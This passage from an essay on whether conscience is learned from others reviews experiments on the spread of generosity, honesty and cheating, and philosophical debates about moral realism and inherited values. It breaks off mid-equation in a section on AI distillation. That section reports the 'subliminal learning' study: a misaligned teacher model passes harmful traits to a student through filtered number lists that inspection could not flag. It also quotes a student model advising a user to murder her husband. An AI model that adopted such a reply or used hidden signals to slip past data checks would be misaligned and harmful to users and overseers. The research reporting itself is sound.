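Four rounds later, players were still giving about 0.17 tokens more for each extra token a stranger had given. But conditional cooperation, which means cooperating only if enough others do, would produce the same pattern. Someone who has just met generous people may give more because they expect the next group to be generous too, without feeling any more obliged to give. The other group members also saw every contribution.

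In *Low-cost, high-impact altruistic punishment promotes cooperation cascades in human social networks*, Bond (2019) analysed additional laboratory games in a similar way. Cooperation spread from person to person in all of them, and it spread further and lasted longer when punishment cost the punisher little and the target a lot.

### Neighbours who stay put

Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, tested whether giving would also spread through a fixed network, which is closer to how people live. In each of 113 online games, 24 people played ten rounds with the same five neighbours. In some networks, most of a player's neighbours were also neighbours of each other, while in others few were. The network's structure did not significantly affect how much people gave.

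In 30 of the games, computer-controlled players secretly took four of the 24 places and gave either everything or nothing in every round. People gave more with a neighbour who gave everything and less with one who gave nothing, so they were conditional cooperators. In another 20 games, Suri and Watts placed the generous computer players next to each other, so that some people had one as a neighbour and others were two steps away. People two steps away gave slightly less than usual, whereas they should have given more if giving were contagious. People with two generous neighbours also gave less than people with one, perhaps because so much generosity made free riding more tempting.

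An effect as small as 0.07 tokens per token might go unnoticed in 20 games, so the two studies do not flatly contradict each other. Suri and Watts also point out that Fowler and Christakis measured something different. When players change groups every round, each step through the network also takes a round, so part of the apparent spread may be players repeating their own earlier behaviour. The fixed networks separate this persistence from spread, and in them only direct neighbours were affected. On this evidence, a generous person influences the people who deal with them, but there is little reason to expect generosity to spread further.

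Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, rebuilt the reshuffled game with AI language models as the players. Their study shows how easily a general rise in giving can be mistaken for a cascade, though it is not evidence about people. Sixteen simulated players at four tables played five rounds. In each test, the researchers added one sentence to every player's description, expressing one of several rival explanations of a cascade, such as imitation, a sense of what people normally give, or an expectation of being treated as one has seen others treated.

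The imitation sentence, "You tend to do what the people around you were doing," raised average giving by 1.76 credits, from 5.93. Players with this sentence already gave 7.3 credits in the first round, compared with 5.7 without it, so nearly all of the rise was there before anyone had seen what others gave and giving could have spread. The sentence about what people normally give also raised giving from the first round, but by less, and the one about being treated as others are had no clear effect. Imitation might still have played some part in later rounds, but testing that would require changing what the players could see.

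Fowler and Christakis were less likely to make this mistake, because Fehr and Gächter had assigned players to groups at random and their own reanalysis adjusted for what a player had given before being influenced. We also have good reason not to apply the simulation's results to people, because in a companion game with punishment, simulated players gave no more after others had punished them, and about half of the punishment fell on players who had given at least the average.

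### Why honest people have honest friends

Outside the laboratory, people tend to choose friends who are like themselves, a tendency sociologists call homophily. This makes it hard to tell whether friends act alike because one influenced the other. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, give the example of a boy called Ian who jumps off a bridge after his friend Joey. Joey's example may have inspired Ian, or Joey may have infected him with a parasite that suppresses the fear of falling. They may have become friends because both enjoy jumping off bridges, because they met at a club for thrill-seekers, or because they share a love of roller coasters that comes from the same taste for thrills. Or both may have jumped because the bridge was collapsing. Restraining Joey would stop Ian from jumping only if Joey's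 example or his parasite was the cause.

Good conduct can appear to spread strongly between friends even when it doesn't spread at all, because similar people tend to become friends. Suppose that half of a town returns 80 per cent of the wallets it finds and the other half returns 20 per cent. Nobody influences anybody, but four in five friendships are between people from the same half. Someone whose friend returned a wallet last year then has a 61 per cent chance of returning one they find this year, compared with 39 per cent for someone whose friend kept one.

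Following the same people over time does not solve the problem. Among people who kept a wallet last year, 41 per cent of those with a friend who returned one will return one this year, compared with only 26 per cent of those with a friend who kept one. The gap arises because some of the people who kept a wallet were scrupulous but acted out of character last year, and scrupulous people are more likely to have scrupulous friends. A researcher might wrongly conclude that honest friends had reformed them.

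Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, such as age and income, but scrupulousness is hard to measure. Shalizi and Thomas prove that no analysis of such data can separate influence from homophily unless the researcher accounts for the unmeasured trait or makes strong assumptions. In earlier research on obesity, Christakis and Fowler had proposed using one-sided friendships to get around this problem. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey does not name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network with no influence and still found this asymmetry. Random assignment avoids the problem because the participants do not choose each other.

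### Generosity, greed and cheating

In December 2012 a customer at a drive-through café in Winnipeg paid for the order of the stranger behind, and more than 220 customers in turn did the same. Each paid roughly what their own order would have cost, so passing on the favour was nearly free. Tsvetkova and Macy (2014) recount the case in *The Social Contagion of Generosity* and report an experiment in which passing on a favour cost money. They paid online workers one or two dollars plus a bonus of one dollar. A worker could keep the bonus, or give it up so that a randomly chosen stranger could take part for the same pay. Some workers learned that another participant's donation had given them their place, while others had received theirs from the researchers.

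Workers gave up the bonus in 68 per cent of 1,070 decisions. Those who had their place because of a donor had about seven times the odds of donating, but the share who donated rose only a little because most people were not close to changing their decision. Of the 327 people who made the decision more than once, only 47 ever varied it. Receiving further donations had no additional effect.

People who saw up to 75 donations were also more likely to donate than people who saw none. Beyond 75, the donation rate was no longer clearly higher. Tsvetkova and Macy suggest that onlookers come to feel that their own help is not needed. Among people who saw many donations, those who had received one were less inclined to stop giving. The main results only narrowly reached statistical significance, so they need replication.

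Greed may spread more easily than generosity. In *Paying It Forward* (2014), the psychologists Kurt Gray, Adrian Ward and Michael Norton told participants that a stranger had divided six dollars with them, and gave them an envelope containing six dollars, three dollars or nothing. Each participant then divided another six dollars with someone new. People who had received all six dollars were no more generous than people who had received a fair three. Those who had received nothing gave an average of only $1.32. They might have been making up for the money they had missed out on, but the pattern recurred when people divided pleasant and tedious tasks instead. Bad mood seemed to be the cause, because cheering people up weakened the effect.

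In experiments reported in 2019, the economist Eugen Dimant similarly found that antisocial behaviour was generally more contagious than prosocial behaviour. Feeling close to the other person strengthened the spread of bad conduct more than that of good conduct.

*Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (Jordan, Rand and colleagues, 2013) describes three earlier experiments in fixed networks in which only selfishness spread. Players could see how much their neighbours earned, and selfish neighbours earned more. Jordan and colleagues used a game that did not show neighbours' earnings, in which each player could give up 50 points per neighbour to give every neighbour 100. Both cooperation and selfishness spread. The odds that a selfish player would switch to cooperation were about three and a half times as high if all their neighbours cooperated as if none did. In networks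 where players could often change partners, selfishness remained contagious, but players took up cooperation largely regardless of what their neighbours did. Jordan and colleagues suspect that these players wanted to attract new partners, which would be a matter of calculation rather than conscience.

The best-known experiment on cheating appears in *Contagion and Differentiation in Unethical Behavior* (2009), by Francesca Gino, Shahar Ayal and Dan Ariely. Students at Carnegie Mellon University had five minutes to solve 20 arithmetic puzzles and were offered payment for each one solved. Some could shred their answer sheets and report any score they liked. In some sessions, an actor stood up after about a minute, claimed to have solved everything, and left with the full payment. According to Ariely's later book *The (Honest) Truth About Dishonesty*, students reported solving about 7 puzzles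 when someone checked their answers and 12 when they could shred them. They reported 15 if they had also seen the actor cheat while posing as a fellow student, but only 9 if the actor wore a T-shirt from a rival university.

If these figures are right, people copy cheats they identify with and distance themselves from other cheats, so exposure to cheating alone does not explain the results. But there is reason for caution, because in 2021 a journal retracted a 2012 paper on honesty by Gino, Ariely and three others over fabricated data, and in 2025 Harvard revoked Gino's tenure after an investigation found research misconduct in four papers. Gino and Ariely both deny fabricating data, and the 2009 experiment does not appear in any of the papers in question.

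In 2020, Haesung Jung and colleagues reviewed 88 studies with about 25,000 participants and found that seeing someone help raised people's own helpfulness by a little under half a standard deviation on average. Many of these studies measured help soon after the example, so they are weak evidence of a lasting change.

The apparent advantage of bad conduct may come from self-interest rather than from vice being more infectious, since people gain money by copying a cheat and lose it by copying a donor. The difference still matters for a population, because in the model by Cohen and colleagues cooperation suffers when defection is even slightly easier to copy.

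### Stories about virtue

Moral stories seem to favour virtue. The biologist Kevin Laland and his colleagues tested this in *Social transmission favours the 'morally good' over the 'merely arousing'* (Stubbersfield, Dean and colleagues, 2019) using transmission chains, which resemble the children's game of whispering a message from ear to ear. The first person in each chain read ten very short stories and wrote down what they remembered, the next person read that account, and so on through four people. Each story had two forms. For example, a cyclist's tyre was flat either because somebody had slashed it or because of a thorn.

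Stories that people had rated as morally good lost fewer details in retelling. A high rating for moral badness made no such difference, and moral stories as a group did not survive better than the rest. In another experiment, which also measured participants' sweating as a sign of arousal, morally good stories had the same advantage, and more arousing stories survived less well.

These results give Sperber's "attractors" some experimental support, since retelling preserved some kinds of content better than others. However, they concern memory, and don't show whether someone who accurately retells a story about a returned wallet would return one himself. The first experiment had only 40 participants, and none of them had to do anything good.

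### Honesty that nobody can check

In *Lies in Disguise* (2013), the economists Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi asked participants to roll a die in private and report the result. Participants received one Swiss franc per point reported, except that a six paid nothing. The researchers could not prove that a particular person had lied, but they could compare all the reports with what fair dice should produce.

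About 6.4 per cent of participants reported a six. Nobody gains by falsely claiming a six, so these people were presumably honest. Since an honest person has a one-in-six chance of rolling a six, about six times as many people, or 39 per cent, must have been honest altogether. Roughly a fifth lied as much as they could. Many others told smaller lies, for instance by claiming a four when a five would have paid more, perhaps to look honest to the researchers or to themselves.

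Later research supports the general picture. *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (2019), by Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond, combined 90 experiments of this kind, with more than 44,000 participants. On average, people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

Such honesty persists even when no one is watching and lying would pay more, but one die roll cannot show where it came from. Simon Gächter and the economist Jonathan Schulz looked for its origins in *Intrinsic Honesty and the Prevalence of Rule Violations across Societies* (2016). They gave 2,568 young people in 23 countries a task in which they rolled a die twice and had to report the first roll. They also rated each country by its levels of corruption, tax evasion and political fraud in 2003, when the participants were too young to have contributed to them.

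Honest reports would earn 2.5 units on average, reporting the better of two rolls about 3.5, and always claiming the maximum 5. Participants from countries with more rule-breaking claimed more, but the average in every country was well below 5. The reports often resembled those of people who had picked the better roll, so many participants apparently wanted an excuse for cheating. Growing up among rule-breakers may make people less honest in private, or loosen their idea of what counts as a lie. But Gächter and Schulz could not assign people to countries at random, and countries with less corruption are usually richer and have better schools, which could also explain the difference.

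In an experiment published in 2015, Andreas Diekmann, Wojtek Przepiorka and Heiko Rauhut had 466 people privately roll dice and report the results. Some participants learned how often earlier participants had apparently lied. This information increased lying, although nobody risked punishment either way. The result supports the main claim of the Carnegie Mellon experiment with independent data. It also suggests that some people feel pressure to be honest only if they believe others are honest too, as we would expect if they had the majority-following conscience described by Odouard and colleagues.

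For *Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (2019), Alain Cohn and three colleagues had assistants hand more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets to staff at hotels, banks, museums and other public places in 40 countries, then recorded whether anyone emailed the owner. Staff emailed about 40 per cent of the owners when the wallet held no money and 51 per cent when it held about 13 dollars. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tried about 94 dollars, and the rate rose to 72 per cent. If staff had cared only about money, the rate should have fallen as the amount increased.

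Staff were also more likely to contact the owner if the wallet contained a key, which had value only to the owner. The effect of the key looks like kindness. The effect of the money fits better with not wanting to feel like a thief, which is closer to conscience. But the staff were not entirely unobserved, because the person who handed over the wallet had seen who accepted it.

### Habits learned under other rules

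People who are used to behaving well because it benefits them may continue when it no longer does. Alexander Peysakhovich and David Rand tested this in *Habits of Virtue* (2016). Participants first played games in which two people repeatedly chose whether to cooperate. In one group, each round had a seven-in-eight chance of being followed by another, so players benefited from keeping a partner's goodwill. In the other group, the chance was one in eight, and players gained more by being selfish. Afterwards, everyone played the same anonymous one-off games, such as dividing money with a stranger.

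People from the long games gave more in these later games, trusted others more and were more willing to punish selfishness. The effect appeared mainly in people who tended to rely on intuition. Those who tended to deliberate seem to have noticed that the rules had changed. This suggests a habit more than a considered moral conviction, although people can feel guilty without deliberating.

In 2017, Michael Stagnaro, Antonio Arechar and Rand partly replicated the result using a public goods game in which a central authority fined people who gave little. Participants who had played with effective fines later shared more with strangers in a game without fines. Unlike in the earlier study, however, they were no more willing to punish selfish people.

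Good conduct in the later games of these experiments cost participants money, and the original rules and partners were gone. But the games were played in the same session, and the change may wear off as soon as people return to ordinary life. The change also came from a set of rules, without anyone having to set a moral example.

### A year with a mentor

The strongest experimental evidence comes from Germany. In *The Formation of Prosociality* (2020), Fabian Kosse and four colleagues studied 590 children from disadvantaged families, aged about seven to nine. They randomly chose 212 to be offered a place in a mentoring programme called "Balu und Du". Each child in the programme spent one afternoon a week for about a year with a volunteer, usually a university student. They spent the time on activities such as cooking, visiting a zoo or playing football, rather than on lessons in morality.

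Kosse and colleagues combined several measures of prosocial disposition: how much children gave away in games, how much they trusted people, and how considerate their mothers thought they were. Mentoring raised the combined score by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, and the difference remained two years after the programme ended. The increase closed much of the gap between these children and those from better-off families. Because the researchers assigned places in the programme by lottery, neither genes nor parents' choice of company for their children can explain the result.

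In a follow-up study, *Malleability of Preferences for Honesty* (2021), Johannes Abeler, Armin Falk and Kosse gave the children a private reporting task in which they could earn more by lying. About four years after the programme had ended, the mentored children were significantly more honest than the others. Kindness alone is a less likely explanation for this result than for generosity in a game, because a child who lies in such a task takes nothing from anyone they can picture.

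This is a case of oblique transmission, but what the mentors transmitted is less clear. Kosse and colleagues found signs that a prosocial role model and frequent, intense contact with an adult both mattered. But they did not compare generous mentors with selfish ones, so the children may have become more honest because someone paid attention to them rather than because they adopted their mentors' standards. A child might also have imagined what the mentor would think of a lie, though after four years that would be close to what people mean by conscience.

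The table applies the three tests to the experiments on people. "Passed" means that the good conduct continued on average or in a substantial share of people, not necessarily in everyone.

| Study | Conduct | Unobserved | At a cost | After the source had gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fowler and Christakis | Giving in changing groups | Not applied: groups saw each gift | Passed | Passed, for a few rounds |
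| Suri and Watts | Giving among fixed neighbours | Not applied | Passed, by direct neighbours only | Not applied |
| Jordan and colleagues | Cooperating with neighbours | Not applied | Passed | Not applied |
| Tsvetkova and Macy | Giving up a bonus | Partly: anonymous to other participants | Passed, by a small margin | Not applied over time |
| Gray, Ward and Norton | Dividing money or tasks | Partly: anonymous to the recipient | Not passed: generosity had no effect beyond fairness | Not applied over time |
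| Gino, Ayal and Ariely | Reporting a test score | Applied, but cheating spread | Applied, but cheating spread | Not applied |
| Diekmann and colleagues | Reporting a die roll | Applied, but lying spread | Applied, but lying spread | Not applied |
| Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi | Reporting a die roll | Passed, by about 39 per cent | Passed, by the same people | Not applied |
| Gächter and Schulz | Reporting a die roll | Passed in part, less where rule-breaking was common | Passed in part | Not applied |
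| Cohn and colleagues | Returning wallets | Partly | Passed | Not applied |
| Peysakhovich and Rand | Sharing in one-off games | Partly: anonymous to other players | Passed | Passed, within one session |
| Kosse and colleagues | Giving, trust and consideration | Not applied | Passed in the games | Passed, after two years |
| Abeler, Falk and Kosse | Private honesty | Passed | Passed | Passed, after about four years |
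| Stubbersfield and colleagues | Remembering moral stories | Not applied | Not applied | Not applied |

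## Whether a conscience that spreads is a reliable moral guide

Experiments can show that people have adopted a moral standard, but not that anyone should live by it. Most people will welcome the finding that mentored children in Germany became more honest, because they already think honesty is good. If a criminal gang had mentored the children, a year of warm attention might have made them loyal to the gang instead.

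### Huckleberry Finn on the raft

*The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) made an episode from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884) a standard example in moral philosophy. Huck, a boy, is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. As they near the place where Jim will be free, Huck realises that he is depriving Jim's owner, Miss Watson, of her property. She has never harmed him, and he feels so guilty that he almost wishes he were dead. He feels worse when Jim says he will steal his own children if he cannot buy them. Huck resolves to go ashore and report Jim, and his misery lifts at once.

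As Huck paddles off, Jim calls out that Huck is his only friend, and Huck feels sick. Two men hunting for runaways then ask whether the man on the raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell the truth, can't get the words out, and says the man is white. Afterwards he is sure he has done wrong and blames his weakness.

Bennett points out that all of Huck's reasons favour betraying Jim. Huck has only a feeling to set against them, which Bennett calls sympathy, his term for every kind of fellow-feeling. Sympathy may lead someone to help, but it is not a judgement that one ought to.

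If conscience consists of majority norms that a person has internalised, Huck has a fully functioning one. He feels its pressure on an empty river, far from the people who taught him, and he is relieved when he decides to obey it, although obeying means losing his friend Jim. But this definition of conscience gives him no reason to turn Jim in.

Bennett's other example is Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps. Himmler told SS generals that they had remained decent men while carrying out mass murder. He suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which Bennett, like Himmler's doctor, attributes to a conflict between his principles and his sympathies. The three tests for telling conscience from copied conduct would not rule out someone like him, because they concern how firmly a person holds a standard, not what the standard requires. Himmler is also a problem for the majority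 definition. He called the killings a glorious page of history that nobody would ever write, which suggests that most Germans did not openly share the norm he was following.

In *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, Clarke (2020) argues that a careful reading of the novel, especially its last chapters, does not support the lessons philosophers have drawn from it. In those chapters, Huck goes along with Tom Sawyer's game of rescuing Jim, which keeps Jim locked in a hut for weeks when the boys could have freed him quickly. People sometimes feel sympathy for those their principles require them to harm, so Bennett's distinction holds even if Huck is a bad example of it. But the last chapters are a reason not to expect too much of sympathy.

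### Where a dissenter's standard comes from

Hannah Arendt, a philosopher who had fled Nazi Germany, thought that people who merely absorb their society's norms lack something essential to conscience. In *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (1964), she recalled how easily respectable Germans had exchanged one set of norms for another. She thought the few who refused to take part did so because they asked whether they could go on living with themselves after doing certain things, not because they had a better set of rules. On this view, a conscience must be able to judge the community. The internalisers in Odouard and colleagues' simulations follow whatever the majority does, so they would have adopted the new norms as the respectable Germans did.

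Arendt's question does not fully explain where a dissenter's standard comes from, because what people can live with depends partly on what they have learned to find shameful. Huck, for example, could hardly live with himself for helping Jim.

Bennett answers that people can check their principles against their sympathies. The poet Wilfred Owen went to the First World War as an enthusiastic soldier, and what he saw there made him almost a pacifist. One of his poems describes a man dying in a gas attack, and ends by calling it a lie that dying for one's country is sweet and fitting. Owen had learned that principle from his society, but he did not need to be taught a rule about gas to feel horror at the man's death.

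However, sympathy itself depends partly on inheritance and upbringing. Twin and adoption studies found that both genes and parental praise affect how much children care about others. Upbringing can also weaken the sympathy that is supposed to correct it. Bennett cites Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century American theologian, who taught that the saved will rejoice when they see the damned in torment, because they will know that God has no pity for the damned.

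Bennett also does not think sympathy should always override principles. A mother who can't bear to hand her frightened, sick baby to a doctor ought to do it anyway. Principles also help people act well when they are too angry or depressed to feel much for anyone.

A dissenter can also use some of a community's norms to criticise its other norms. Bennett notes that Huck never considers whether a person can be property at all. If a person cannot be property, helping Jim escape is not theft, and Huck could have reached that conclusion without giving up the rule against stealing. In 1688 four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, sent their fellow Quakers a protest against slavery. They appealed to the rule of treating others as one would wish to be treated, which every Quaker accepted. Philadelphia's Quakers did not forbid members to own slaves until 1776. The protesters had inherited their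 standard, and they dissented by applying it to enslaved people, whom their neighbours had left out.

People can dissent even if they learn all their standards from others, provided that those standards conflict and somebody notices the conflict. Models that track only one norm at a time leave out this possibility.

### Street's argument, applied to culture

Comparing one inherited norm with another helps only if some of them are sound to begin with. The philosopher Sharon Street gave an influential reason to doubt that they are in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), which argues against moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong, or good or bad, whatever anybody thinks about them. Street starts from the claim that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. Creatures who saw kinship as a reason to attack someone would have left few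 descendants, and people nearly everywhere do value their own survival, care for their children and return favours.

Street does not think that people inherit finished moral judgements. In her view they inherit more basic tendencies, such as feeling drawn to help someone who has helped them, while culture and upbringing probably explain most of the differences in their judgements. She adds that the same argument would work for any other cause of people's values, provided that its influence is extensive enough and that scientists can explain the influence better without mentioning moral truth. Adapted to cultural transmission, it runs as follows:

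1. People acquire most of their moral standards from parents, elders and peers.
2. Which standards spread depends on how easily people copy them, how hard parents try to instil them, who punishes breaches, who has power and which groups prosper.
3. If none of this has any relation to an independent moral truth, a conscience that matched that truth would be a lucky accident.
4. If there is a relation, standards must spread because they are true. But the causes in step 2 explain their spread without that assumption.
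5. Therefore, either people have no good reason to trust their consciences, or moral truth depends on what people value.

Street compares someone in the position described in step 3 to a sailor bound for Bermuda who lets the wind and tides push the boat, and who would get there only by luck. Street argues that reflection doesn't solve the problem if chance supplied all of a person's values, because people can only test some of their values against others, and the values they test with would be as suspect as the rest.

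Step 4 rests on comparing two explanations of a moral belief, one that assumes the belief is true and one that doesn't. Parents who believed that they should care for their children left more descendants because they did care for them, and assuming the belief is true explains nothing more. Truth is even less useful for explaining why people favour their own group over outsiders, a tendency that many now think is wrong. The same comparison applies to beliefs spread by culture. For example, if tenants believe that withholding rent is a sin, their landlord's control of the local school may fully explain the belief.

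Street concludes that realism is false, since she finds it far-fetched that most of our values are mistaken. She sketches an alternative in which a judgement is true for a person if it would survive testing against all their other values. Huck could then be wrong about Jim by the standard of his own values. But the view has the drawback that a Himmler whose values fitted together perfectly would be making no mistake.

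The first step of the cultural argument is well supported, but the second is less secure because modellers have mostly shown how norms could have spread, not how they did. Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, concedes that all such explanations are speculative. He thinks they still count against realism, because we have no need to believe in independent moral facts if something simpler could account for our beliefs. The fourth step is also harder to defend for culture than for genes, because people sometimes weigh arguments when deciding whether to adopt a norm, and natural selection involves no such reasoning.

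### Moral progress as a reply

The philosopher Michael Huemer builds a defence of realism on that difference in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016). He begins with the history of moral opinion. Slavery was once widely accepted and is now illegal everywhere. European governments have given up judicial torture, women have gained the vote, and the murder rate in Europe has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. Huemer argues that these changes came too quickly for genetic evolution to explain. He also doubts that cultural drift explains them, because opinion on many separate issues moved towards treating people as equals for centuries, in nearly every part of the world.

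Huemer's explanation is that people have some ability to see moral truths by reasoning, though bias and custom usually get in the way. In each generation, a few people are slightly less biased than their neighbours and see slightly more of these truths. In the seventeenth century, for example, John Locke argued for tolerating people of other religions, but not atheists. Once people had accepted his view, later reformers could extend toleration further. This explanation doesn't require anyone to escape their culture entirely, so Huemer can accept nearly everything psychologists report about the influence of genes and upbringing.

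Cofnas explains the same trend without appealing to moral truth. Many people adopt liberal values because they benefit from them. Richer and safer societies also make it easier to empathise with others, which encourages those values further. Cofnas argues that empathy does not track moral truth either, because its origins are open to an evolutionary debunking argument. If he is right, Bennett's check on bad principles is open to the same doubt as the principles themselves.

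Self-interest explains why women wanted the vote better than it explains why men granted it, so the explanation depends heavily on empathy. Someone who empathises with a slave learns how much the slave suffers. That knowledge brings people closer to the moral truth only if suffering matters morally, and neither philosopher can settle that from the history of opinion.

Huemer says reformers succeed partly because they tend to be writers, professors and leaders, with more influence than most people. This is a weakness in his account, because influential people can spread their errors just as effectively. In the early twentieth century, professors and progressive reformers campaigned for the compulsory sterilisation of people they considered unfit, and about thirty American states passed laws allowing it.

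Another realist, Enoch (2010), accepts in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism* that a moral assumption is unavoidable, and assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Natural selection favours beliefs that help people survive, so on this assumption those beliefs will tend to be roughly true, even though nobody detected their truth. Critics object that he assumes the kind of knowledge that is in dispute. His reply is also weaker for culture than for genes, because punishment can stabilise any norm, including ones, such as duelling, that help nobody survive.

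The cultural argument therefore does not refute moral realism, but it does undermine any claim that a norm is true because it is popular. It gives us most reason to doubt norms that spread by force or because they served the powerful. We have more reason to trust a norm that spread among people who were free to argue about it and to hear from those it harmed, though even they could all make the same mistake.

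### Taking a moral view on trust

Huemer thinks people can know slavery is wrong even if they only learned it from their culture. He compares this to knowing the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. He could not say how scientists worked that out, but he knows it because he trusts a society whose scientists used a reliable method.

Many philosophers think morality is different. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills imagines Eleanor, who has begun to wonder whether eating meat is wrong. Instead of thinking it through, Eleanor asks a reliable friend, who tells her it is, and she believes her friend. Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but argues that she lacks moral understanding, which includes the ability to explain why something is wrong and to work out the answer in similar cases. If someone asked Eleanor about leather shoes, she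 would have to go back to her friend. Hills also thinks Eleanor cannot give up meat for the reasons that make eating it wrong, because she does not grasp them.

Paulina Sliwa replied in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012) that trusting others about morality is no more problematic than trusting them about anything else. People often ask friends for moral advice, and we tend to think better of people who do. A man who is furious with his brother may know that he can't judge fairly whether to cut him out of his will, so the responsible thing is to ask a calmer friend. If someone asked whether torturing people for fun is wrong, we would be troubled that they needed to ask, rather than that they trusted the answer.

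Sliwa is right that someone can act well on another person's word, as a child does when she returns a wallet because her mother says she should. Everyone starts out that way. But to judge the community, a person needs what Hills describes, an understanding of why acts are right or wrong. Someone who knows only the rule about wallets may not see that it also covers money a bank has paid into her account by mistake, or notice when following a rule defeats its purpose. Huck accepted what his society told him about property, and because he didn't understand why theft is wrong, he could not see that the rule against it did not apply to Jim.

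### Upbringing, persuasion and manipulation

Even a sound conscience might not belong to the person who has it. Harry Frankfurt argued in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) that people make a desire their own by wanting to act on it, wherever it came from. An addict who hates his craving is at odds with it, whereas a woman who is glad that her conscience stops her from keeping wallets she finds has made it hers.

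Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) contains a well-known counterexample. Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard because of values she has developed over many years. Her colleague Beth has other interests until brainwashers hired by their dean give her Ann's values overnight. Beth now endorses her devotion to work as wholeheartedly as Ann does, yet Mele thinks that only Ann's values are her own. If he is right, whether a person's values are her own depends partly on how she acquired them.

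But hardly anybody chooses how they acquire their first values. To persuade someone is to offer reasons that they can examine and reject. Parents cannot begin that way with a two-year-old, and some of their methods look like manipulation. Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulating someone means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions worse by the manipulator's own standards. A landlord who teaches his tenants that withholding rent is a sin is manipulating them if he does not believe it, but is sincere if he does, however convenient the belief may be. The women on Ifaluk who dress up as child-eating ghosts are a mixed case. The women know that the danger they teach children to believe in is not real, but they presumably think it right that children should be afraid to misbehave.

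John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) suggests a test that values acquired through upbringing can pass. Roughly, a value is a person's own if they would not have resisted the way they acquired it, had they been aware of the process and able to think clearly. Few adults would object to learning that a kind mentor's company in childhood had made them more honest. Beth would probably object to what the dean did, unless the brainwashing also made her approve of such methods. Parents can create a similar problem by teaching a child that it is wicked to question what they say, because a person taught this may be unable to apply the test fairly.

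A conscience that someone caught from the people around them can also be a reliable moral guide, as long as they are able to examine it later. Bennett similarly says that people can live by principles and still control what those principles are. Huck never discovers this. He cannot imagine having any morality other than the one he learned in rural Missouri, so he resolves to do whatever comes handiest. Later in the novel, when he feels guilty about something he had no part in, he says he would poison a yellow dog that had no more sense than a conscience.

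## How values pass from one AI model to the next

AI models allow better-controlled experiments on inherited values than families do, because developers can train two copies of one model on data that differ in a single respect and then compare them, while nobody can raise the same child twice. Most of these experiments concern trivial preferences, but a few involve lying or blackmail.

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model on a large body of text, then adjust them by fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on chosen examples. Many of these examples now come from other models. In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Feng, Springer and colleagues point out in *Regularization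 Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) that models also filter training text and judge answers for other models.

Distillation resembles biological inheritance in that student models take on traits of their teachers, sometimes in ways that no developer intended. But parents pass on a random half of their genes, whereas developers choose which of a teacher's outputs the student learns from. A student can also have any number of teachers, including an earlier version of itself. Teachers also pass on what they acquired through training, much as Darwin believed organisms could pass on habits, an idea biologists have since abandoned. Distillation is therefore closer to oblique transmission, in which the young learn from adults other than their parents, with the developer choosing the teachers and able to read all the training material in advance.

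### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

Checking a model's training data in advance is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything other than numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists. The copy never saw the instruction about owls.

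When the researchers asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more than 60 per cent of the time. Students whose teacher had no favourite named it 12 per cent of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). The effect, which the researchers call subliminal learning, also appeared with other animals and with trees, and when the teacher wrote code or worked through maths problems instead. *Nature* published the study in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

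Other researchers had found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure computer code also gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects, a case of what AI researchers call misalignment. Cloud and colleagues had a misaligned teacher write numbers and removed those with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, according to Scientific American. Students trained on the remaining numbers still became misaligned. One told a user who had had enough of her husband that "the best solution is to murder him in his sleep," a quote Live Science used in the title of its article.

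BestHub's *How Subconscious Learning in Large Language Models Can Transfer Behavioral Biases*, a secondary summary, reports violent, antisocial or deceptive answers to about 10 per cent of neutral questions. The owl teacher was following a direct instruction, whereas a misaligned teacher may answer many questions harmlessly, so this figure does not show that misalignment transfers less readily than a preference for owls.

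The result also held when the misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on maths problems and the researchers kept only correct solutions that looked harmless. They searched the data for traces of the traits, by hand and with other models, but did not reliably find any. Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed the study for *Nature*, compared the effect to students in an underwater basket weaving course taking up their professor's drinking and gambling, though the professor never mentioned either in class.

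### Why close relatives acquire the trait

Lists of numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano changed other copies of GPT-4.1 nano but not Alibaba's Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o influenced each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same earlier version. So the lists seem to contain patterns that affect only closely related models.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose that teacher and student start with identical weights, and that a small change Δ turns one copy into the teacher. The student then takes one small training step S towards reproducing the teacher's outputs. In a simplified version, which measures the student's error by squared differences,

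S · Δ ≈ η |JΔ|²

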